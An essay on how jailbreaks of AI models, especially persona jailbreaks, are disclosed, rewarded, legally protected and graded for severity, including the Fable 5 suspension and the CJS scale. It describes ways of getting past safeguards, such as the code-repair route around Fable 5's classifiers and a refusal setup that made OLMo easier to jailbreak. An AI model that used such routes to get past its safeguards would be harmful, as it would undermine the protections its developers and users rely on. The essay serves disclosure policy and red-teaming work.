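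Language models have made software flaws much easier to find. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects that found 1,587 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, but maintainers had patched only 75 by 22 May 2026. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), from the same mailing-list thread, Bachmeyer argues against embargoes for flaws found with public language models. Anyone with a similar model could find the same flaw, and several groups had reported the same one while the first report was still under embargo. He would treat such flaws as already public and fix them in the open if that is faster.

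The strength of his argument depends on how likely rediscovery is. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw in any given month is q, the chance that someone finds it during an embargo of m months is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If the monthly chance were a hypothetical 5%, a three-month embargo would have a 14% chance of failing in this way. If it were 30%, the embargo would have a 66% chance of failing.

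Many persona jailbreaks are probably closer to the second case, because ordinary users invented the basic idea within months of ChatGPT's release. But Bachmeyer's remedy suits open-source software, where outsiders can help write the patch. Only OpenAI can repair a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, so early publication would attract more attackers but no one else who could fix the problem. His argument supports short embargoes on persona jailbreaks better than it supports having none.

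### Several developers at once

The routine for reporting software flaws works best when a flaw affects only one product. Language models learn from similar data and often have similar designs, so a weakness in one may also exist in others. Stanford researcher Ruth Appel calls such flaws "transferable" in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

A researcher with a transferable jailbreak has to contact every affected company, often on different terms. Suppose one company repairs its model in two weeks and another needs six months. If the researcher publishes after two weeks, users of the second model are exposed. If the researcher waits, customers of the first company don't learn for months that their product had a weakness. An announcement by the first company could also alert attackers to try the same jailbreak on other companies' models.

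In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, advised companies to decide whether to accept reports of universal jailbreaks, who should assess them, and how long an embargo should last when the weakness affects everyone who uses the model through its API. It recommended settling these questions before reports arrive in large numbers.

### Repairs that are hard to confirm

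According to Cattell and Ghosh (2024), a report about a machine-learning model, unlike one about ordinary software, also has to be statistically valid. A model may refuse a request once and comply with it on the next attempt, so a single bad answer doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

The same difficulty arises when a developer checks a repair. If testers try a jailbreak n times on the repaired model and it fails every time, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

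$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

After 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%. Even then, they would have tested only the prompts they had, and slightly reworded prompts might still work.

A repair may also be only partial, as activation capping was. A software vendor can tell users to install the new version, but a developer with a partial repair can only say that the jailbreak works less often. The researcher and the developer would benefit from agreeing at the start on what will end the embargo, such as a date or a target success rate for the jailbreak, since they may otherwise disagree about whether the repair is finished.

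Cattell and Ghosh note that many complaints about models, such as reports of bias, do not fit the usual definition of a security vulnerability. They propose a separate process called coordinated flaw disclosure, with an independent panel to judge reports and an automated way to verify them.

### Models that nobody can recall

An embargo helps least with an open-weight model, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A warning can still help the developer prepare the next version, and it may help companies that offer the current version put a classifier in front of it.

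Maple and colleagues followed an existing policy for notifying providers of the open-weight models in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Under that policy, a provider could block publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause. In general, they recommend considering how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, how easily people could use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it.

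Besides developers, the consortium consulted child-safety experts in Europe and North America, who reviewed its plan for results on child sexual exploitation. They advised that results for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to this crime, and the consortium expects to publish those results in future. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to keep publishing only figures pooled across models.

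The benchmark's current release gives no separate results for each model and kind of harm. A member organisation had suggested that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and the benchmark cannot yet calculate margins that account for mistakes by its automatic graders.

Maple and colleagues recommend telling developers the general cause of a failure while withholding the test prompts. That suits a benchmark, but a developer who receives a report of a single jailbreak needs the exact prompt.

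### Bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher has to apply to a bug bounty, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report against a rubric the researcher can't see.

Anthropic's own description, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, matches on the main points. The company limits the bounty to jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, and asks researchers to apply. It pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. Ordinary software flaws, such as a misconfigured server, go to a different programme.

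A persona jailbreak could qualify if it gets past the classifiers. One that makes the model abusive or careless with private information would be out of scope, even if it works every time.

Anthropic's terms are more open for cyber jailbreaks. After the US government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the programme pays nothing but accepts reports from anyone and requires no NDA. Researchers can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic.

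In its disclosure rules on HackerOne, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish their findings, but it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. Publication therefore depends on Anthropic's reply, whereas a 90-day maximum would end the embargo on a known date. A researcher who wants a fixed date would have to negotiate one.

The table shows the channels as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them.

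| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Who can use the channel | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | HackerOne programme | Anyone | After agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with express consent |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with express consent |
| Google | Feedback button or legal form | Any user | No process for agreeing a date |
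| SpaceXAI | Email address | Anyone | No process for agreeing a date |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme | Nobody | None |

### What the confidentiality agreements cover

Confidentiality helps keep attackers from using a jailbreak before the company fixes it. The agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe go further. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has resolved, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness, or to tell a government.

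Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They note that Anthropic has strict terms for weapons and open ones for cyberattacks, and attribute the difference to political pressure on the company over Fable 5.

The subjects also differ in a way that could justify some of this. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has repaired the model, which is a good reason to keep the harmful answers secret permanently. It isn't a reason to hide the fact that someone found a jailbreak, or how long the company took to fix it. Customers and governments would need those facts to judge the company's safeguards.

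Strict terms may also drive researchers away from the bounty, and they can then stay silent, publish without warning the company, or sell the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead, and cite hostile online comments about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. One commenter was interested in the subject but thought an NDA was too much to ask. A few comments can't show how many capable testers stayed away, though the companies could find out by asking applicants who dropped out.

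People with contacts inside the companies can also report their findings directly. FAR.AI can reach the developers this way, and Gleave says they listen. But the developers also dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google accepts reports of traditional security flaws but excludes jailbreaks. Its stated reason, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers to receive reports of jailbreaks through its products.

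*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Its title is a quotation expressing the view that product features often carry a risk of abuse. The ability to play a character is a good example.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They and Google may be talking about different repairs. A classifier that recognises dangerous answers can work whatever character the model is playing, and a company can update it quickly. Making a model refuse consistently in every role is a research problem. Even if Google is right that this repair takes a long time, that is no reason to refuse a detailed report, since the people working on it could use the report.

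The two authors tried Google's product channels. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but states there that a submission doesn't guarantee any action. Both channels are meant for reporting a particular answer, and don't give a researcher a way to explain the method behind a jailbreak that produces hundreds of them.

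SpaceXAI's bounty refers people with "model issues" to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. If someone later came to harm, a written record that the company knew about the weakness could help prove negligence. The incentive is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence that it explains why any particular company didn't reply. An outsider couldn't tell whether a company was avoiding liability or had too many messages to answer.

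### Lessons from DEF CON

A public exercise in 2024 showed how much work it takes to handle these reports well. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how organisers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, invited people to find flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

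To earn a prize, participants had to show that the model did not behave as its documentation claimed. The judges also considered whether the problem was important and whether the evidence supported it. Most participants were used to looking for software vulnerabilities, where one working example is usually enough. Many therefore submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer, and the judges sent most reports back.

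On the first day, the judges introduced small prizes of $50 for interesting single examples and kept $500 prizes for evidence of a systematic failure. They soon had so many single-prompt jailbreaks that they stopped paying the smaller prize for them. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer, but after several discussions with the judges he learned to demonstrate wider failures. He earned $2,350 in all, including two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

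This suggests that a developer planning a jailbreak bounty should pay something for a first example and considerably more for evidence that the jailbreak generalises. A limit on small payments would stop people from producing minor variations for money. The organisers also found that talking to participants was essential, and a company that sends only form replies would probably lose people like the engineer.

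The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show only the failures. McGregor and colleagues recommend adding a way for participants to label answers themselves and a reputation system that would let judges spend less time on people whose claims had not matched their data.

The reports also revealed a problem in how the organisers had set up the system. OLMo came with WildGuard, a separate model that screened conversations. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system should have returned a fixed refusal. Instead, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which left it more open to jailbreaks. A flaw reported in "the model" may therefore be in a classifier or in the connection between components, and an outside researcher usually can't tell which.

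Some reports led to changes in the documentation. After one participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, the organisers added a statement that the model was not suitable for legal advice. This statement warns responsible users, but a similar warning would not stop people who use a jailbreak on purpose.

The judges included specialists in law and several kinds of AI research. They sometimes had to work out whether a chemical was dangerous or illegal, and they also had to judge what people in different cultures would consider harmful. A developer that accepts reports on every subject will need access to a similarly wide range of experts.

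The DEF CON exercise did not settle when a developer should publish a flaw, and McGregor and colleagues call the content and timing of disclosure an open question. Participants also had unusually favourable conditions, since the developer had invited them, sat in the same room and published its model openly.

### Standard reports and programmes for safeguard bypasses

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues propose that researchers report flaws to developers in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct, such as protecting privacy, not harming real users and giving developers a chance to act before going public. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and protect researchers who follow the rules.

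The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would route each report to the people it affects, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Longpre told Stanford HAI that users currently either email a developer, and may never hear back, or shame the company on social media. Neither ensures a fix. A standard report would also help developers reproduce problems and decide which to handle first.

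Also in 2025, in UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) looked at how far software practice could help with AI safeguards. They started from the NCSC's existing disclosure guidance and also drew on AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. According to the trade publication Professional Security, they suggest good practice for programmes that offer bounties for safeguard bypasses and for programmes for disclosing them.

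The British agencies thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned that developers might mishandle reports if they didn't have the right arrangements in place beforehand. SpaceXAI's automated reply shows what can happen when a company has an address for reports but no visible process for handling them.

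### Narrower confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but limit what they cover. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem, or after an agreed period even if it had not. They could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

The time limit would restore some of the pressure that software researchers can put on companies. With personas, however, even a general description may help attackers if the weakness is still open, because a skilled person can turn an outline into a working prompt within hours. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing only the company's name, the severity of the weakness and the time since they reported it. That would warn customers without revealing what kind of prompt to try, though it would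 still draw some attention to the model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want bounties to stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. They ask companies to publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since released a draft severity scale for comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A shared scale would make it harder for two companies to give the same jailbreak very different grades.

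The forum had already arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to disclose how much they use it. If they use it regularly, a researcher who tells one company may be telling several, but researchers currently can't know whether they do.

### A central clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose creating an independent clearinghouse in the longer term. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would grade it with specialists' help, then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would set a limited embargo, then help the researcher publish with proper credit after the embargo ended. Participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish figures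 on how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long fixes take.

A small version may be developing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released in July 2026. It forwards reports to CERT/CC, which can coordinate the repair. The tool is at an early stage and works only if companies choose to take part. CERT/CC has decades of experience with vendors, but a company that considers jailbreaks out of scope could ignore a report from CERT/CC too.

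The US government is also setting up a clearinghouse, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, to validate software vulnerabilities that AI systems find and coordinate patches. This is different from handling jailbreaks of the AI systems themselves.

In *AI Openness*, Saini describes private clearing houses for software flaws. These companies pool the flaws that AI models discover, develop fixes under embargo, and deliver the fixes to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. The companies argue that attackers can work backwards from a published patch to an attack within hours. Saini objects that the security of open-source software will increasingly depend on subscriptions and memberships.

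A jailbreak clearinghouse could create a similar divide. Large developers would receive early warnings, while a small company running an open-weight model might not qualify or might not know to join. Opening membership to everyone would solve this but make leaks more likely. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target for thieves.

The clearinghouse's independence would need protection too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all the leading companies to help write the grading rubric and pay for the bounties, which would give those companies influence over how severe their own failures appear. Public funding or a board with outside members might help. The clearinghouse could also become a bottleneck, since it would need the same range of experts as the DEF CON judges did and would face the same volume of reports that is overwhelming software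 maintainers.

When a persona jailbreak works on five companies' models, somebody has to set an embargo for all five. A clearinghouse can do that, but better bounty programmes can't, because no company has the authority to set an embargo for its competitors.

### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model for harmful answers usually violates the developer's usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. The developer can close the researcher's account, and might sue for breach of contract. A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise researchers who follow certain rules in good faith. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from losing access to the model.

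Companies commonly offer safe harbours for software security research, but these may not cover jailbreaks. If a company excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, a researcher can't assume that the programme's legal promises apply to jailbreak research. For example, HackerOne's record for an older Anthropic disclosure programme, which no longer accepts reports, lists the platform's "gold standard" safe harbour, but the separate entry for an AI safe harbour is blank. That may mean only that nobody filled it in, so a researcher would have to ask.

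The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it allows private lawsuits in some cases. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That helps a researcher who types unusual prompts into an account they are entitled to use. But the court expressly left open whether limits on access can come from contracts and policies, or only from technical barriers. It is also unclear whether a model's refusal counts as a technical barrier.

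In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing for a security flaw or vulnerability in a way designed to avoid harm. A jailbreak might count as such a flaw, but a study of whether a persona makes a model more biased fits the definition less well. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies.

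McGregor and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Albert, Penney and Kumar, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, and call for safe harbours that would protect independent testers even where a developer has no formal programme. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by HackerOne employees Cohen and Sherrets, also supports stronger legal protection. Bugcrowd, a competing platform, wants a safe harbour written specifically for AI, with rules of engagement, protection from liability and a standard way to report. Both companies sell bounty services and would benefit from more programmes, but researchers without a commercial interest have asked for much the same thing.

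A promise from one company covers only that company's systems, so a researcher who tests a persona prompt on models from five companies needs five promises. A company also cannot waive criminal laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, which a researcher could break by generating or keeping certain answers. Until the rules are clearer, the safest course is to get written permission before testing, keep records of what was tested and why, and stop once there is enough evidence for a report. This is easier for a university with lawyers than for an independent researcher, who may decide it is safer not to report at all.

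## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and who acts on it?

In June 2026, a private report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline for almost three weeks. People who have described the method publicly say it involved asking the model to repair software, and they do not call it a persona prompt. The case still matters to persona researchers because it shows the consequences a single report can have. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks.

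### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, which has classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests, went to the public. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

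On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

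The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

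The government partly eased its controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

### Who was told, and what was public

Amazon gave its report to the government and did not publish it. In its account, Axios does not say whether Amazon told Anthropic before or after calling officials. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

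It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the weakness before the government learned of it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic could have dismissed the finding during the hours of talks on Friday, so the source's account doesn't show that the company had an earlier warning.

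Reporting a jailbreak to a government is usually a cautious choice, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to make it. In this case, the report had larger immediate effects than most published jailbreaks have had. Researchers can't control how a government responds to a report, much as they can't control a prompt after publishing it.

Most outsiders had to rely on other people's descriptions of the report. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

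### What the bypass showed

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from abilities that Anthropic reserves for selected partners. Even a bypass that reaches nothing dangerous could be a sign that other bypasses will. CNAS adds some support for this worry, citing documentation in which Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

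In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answered that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found through the bypass. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result. Anyone with the report could repeat the test, but few people have it.

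Moussouris described the work as ordinary defence. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to get scripts for testing the repairs. This is consistent with Anthropic's mention of exploit code, because a script may have to trigger a flaw to check whether it has been fixed. A test on known and planted flaws can reveal a gap in a safeguard, but it is weak evidence that the gap would help an attacker find unknown flaws.

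Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Luta Security, the signers had not yet read the report, so their letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence that other models have similar skills.

Anthropic and the officials disagreed partly because Anthropic was measuring what an attacker would gain from this technique, while the officials were worried about what it implied for the rest of the safeguards. The public evidence favours Anthropic on what an attacker would gain, and nothing published shows that the technique gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. The officials' concern depends on how far the technique could be extended, which is harder to measure in a few days. That concern would have justified asking for a quick repair more easily than cutting off every user.

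Politics may also have played a part. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic. The Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

### The cost of the repair

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and Fable 5's is larger than any earlier model's. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it reaches only this margin, and it puts Amazon's finding in that category. A more cautious model gives jailbreakers more harmless requests to unblock, so the number of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

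Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris therefore underestimated how well a developer could block the technique, but she was right that the attempt would make the model worse for defenders. In a later post, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". A developer who tightened a classifier against role-play would face the same trade-off, because it would flag more harmless requests from novelists and language teachers.

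### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode had become a crisis partly because developers and governments had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and outlined the idea on 30 June. Within days it published a longer version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

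Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because attackers then need expertise to pick out the parts that work.
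- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

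Graders add the four scores and convert the total to a level. There is one exception: if the capability gain is 0, they stop, and the finding is CJS-0. With G, B, W and D for the four scores in the order above, and f for the conversion from points to levels, the initial level is

$$L_0 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ f(G+B+W+D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding points on such a scale is similar to multiplying risks, which makes sense for a technique that both does more damage and reaches more people. The separate rule for zero capability gain is needed because three other high scores would still give a high total, even though multiplying by zero would give zero.

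Graders cannot lower the initial level, but they can raise it if the jailbreak is more dangerous than its points indicate, for instance because it has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the sample gradings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields a standard tutorial example of an attack on a database is rated CJS-0.

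Anthropic also uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021, to show that the capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools attackers have at the time. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large. The gain from finding it today would be zero because every scanner already detects it.

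On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 as well, because widely available models could produce the same results.

### Grading a persona finding before and after publication

Three imaginary persona jailbreaks show how publication would affect a grade. All the scores are invented, and the example assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

If a persona gets a model to explain an attack that beginners' tutorials already cover, the capability gain is 0, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. It stays at that level even if a newspaper prints the prompt and discoverability rises to the maximum.

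In another case, an automated search finds an unusual persona that gets expert-level help with several kinds of attack. Capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization are each scored 3. Discoverability is 0 while only the researcher and the developer know the prompt, so the total is 9. Publishing an outline might raise discoverability to 2, and publishing the exact prompt would raise it to 4, for a total of 13.

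The last is an obvious villain persona that makes a model slightly more useful than existing tools for many tasks. It scores 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth and 4 for ease of weaponization. It also scores 4 for discoverability, and publication doesn't change that score because anyone might think of the persona.

| Imaginary finding | Reported privately | Outline published | Exact prompt published |
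|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial material | CJS-0 | CJS-0 | CJS-0 |
| Expert help from an unusual persona | 9 points | 11 points | 13 points |
| Slight help from an obvious persona | 12 points | 12 points | 12 points |

The unusual persona would help attackers far more than the obvious one, but it scores lower before publication, partly because the researcher has kept it private. If the developer uses the scores to decide what to repair first, the more dangerous weakness could wait longer, and its score would rise only after a leak. A developer could avoid this by scoring each private report twice, once as things stand and once as if the prompt were already public.

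Publishing a program that generates such prompts could also raise the score for ease of weaponization, because users would need less skill. Publication on its own doesn't affect the other two axes.

Persona jailbreaks could also plausibly qualify for one of the discretionary increases. The draft lets graders raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. Playing characters is such an ability, but graders would still have to decide whether a classifier that blocks the resulting answers counts as a fix.

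### Developers as their own graders

The draft does not require an independent grader. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading themselves, because a company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to understate successful jailbreaks. They suggest that a company should need its leadership's approval to override an independent expert's grade, and should include the override in published statistics. Repeatedly grading jailbreaks too low would then hurt the company's reputation.

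The floor protects little against this, since it only stops graders from lowering a level after they have chosen the scores. The choice of score matters most at the bottom of the capability axis. In the example, the obvious villain persona has 12 points with a capability gain of 1. If the developer decides that the gain is 0, the finding drops to CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether to score a gain as 0 or 1, and much of the argument over Fable 5 was about this kind of difference.

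Anthropic also began drafting the scale while defending itself on the ground that Amazon's technique added nothing to existing tools, and the same comparison decides a jailbreak's grade. That doesn't make it a bad rule. Shevlane and Dafoe had made a similar comparison with what attackers would have anyway, years before Fable 5 existed. But outsiders will have more reason to trust a score of 0 if someone other than the developer has tested the existing tools.

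### A moving baseline

A jailbreak's level can fall even if nobody fixes it, because capability gain depends on what else is available. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model is rated CJS-3 in June, and in September another company releases an open-weight model that gives anyone the same help. The jailbreak's capability gain drops to 0. The lower level correctly reflects that repairing the first model would now do little to hinder attackers, but it doesn't reflect that attackers as a whole have become more dangerous.

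If every developer compares itself with the others, each can call its own weakness minor because the others have weaknesses too. Shevlane and Dafoe saw the same circularity in decisions to publish. Developers could partly address this by reporting the absolute danger of the output alongside the capability gain. Alternatively, they could exclude rival models that also need a jailbreak and count only what attackers can get without one. Either way, a grade needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, so that readers can tell when it no longer holds.

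An agreed baseline would also help researchers who report a persona jailbreak. They could put the same requests to a few older or freely available models and include the results. Anthropic told officials that other models could do the same, but by then the government had said it would impose the controls, according to the company's source in Axios.

### Harm outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. Its four axes are a poor fit for prejudice and disinformation, which Shah and colleagues' automated persona prompts of 2023 were most effective at eliciting. Anyone can write a racist paragraph without a language model, so a grader who applied the scale literally would give a prompt that produces thousands of them a capability gain of 0. The harm comes from the volume, who reads the output and, for a chatbot used by children, the fact that the model produces such text at all.

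The severity of a jailbreak that threatens privacy is similarly hard to judge. A persona that makes a company's assistant more likely to reveal customers' secrets needn't give anyone new skills. Its severity depends on which secrets the assistant has access to.

*Beyond CVSS*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, proposes grading such findings by their outcome: the kind of harm, the affected audience, real-world exposure and the customer's worst case. Under that approach, a crude persona prompt that produces a serious result would outrank an ingenious one that produces something the customer doesn't care about. But two customers could reasonably grade the same prompt very differently, which a common scale is supposed to prevent.

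Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. The capability gain axis would transfer fairly well to chemical and biological weapons, because graders could again compare the model's help with what experts and novices can get elsewhere. Extending the work to prejudice or manipulation would require different axes.

### Other ways to grade jailbreaks

Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed its own four axes. Universality is how many requests and subjects a jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an AI agent. "Unlocks" are the dangerous abilities it releases. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

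The CJS scale has no separate axis for depth, which would matter for personas. *Persistent Personas?* found that their effect on refusals can fade in long dialogues, and a persona that lapses after a few exchanges is less useful for an attack that takes hours.

The bug-bounty programme 0DIN counts the models and vendors a jailbreak affects and calls this its "blast radius". 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats a technique that defeats ten models as fundamentally more dangerous than one that defeats a single model. The CJS scale measures breadth by tasks and targets, so a persona would get no extra points for working on five companies' models. Those companies, and anyone trying to arrange an embargo among them, would still want to know that it works on all five.

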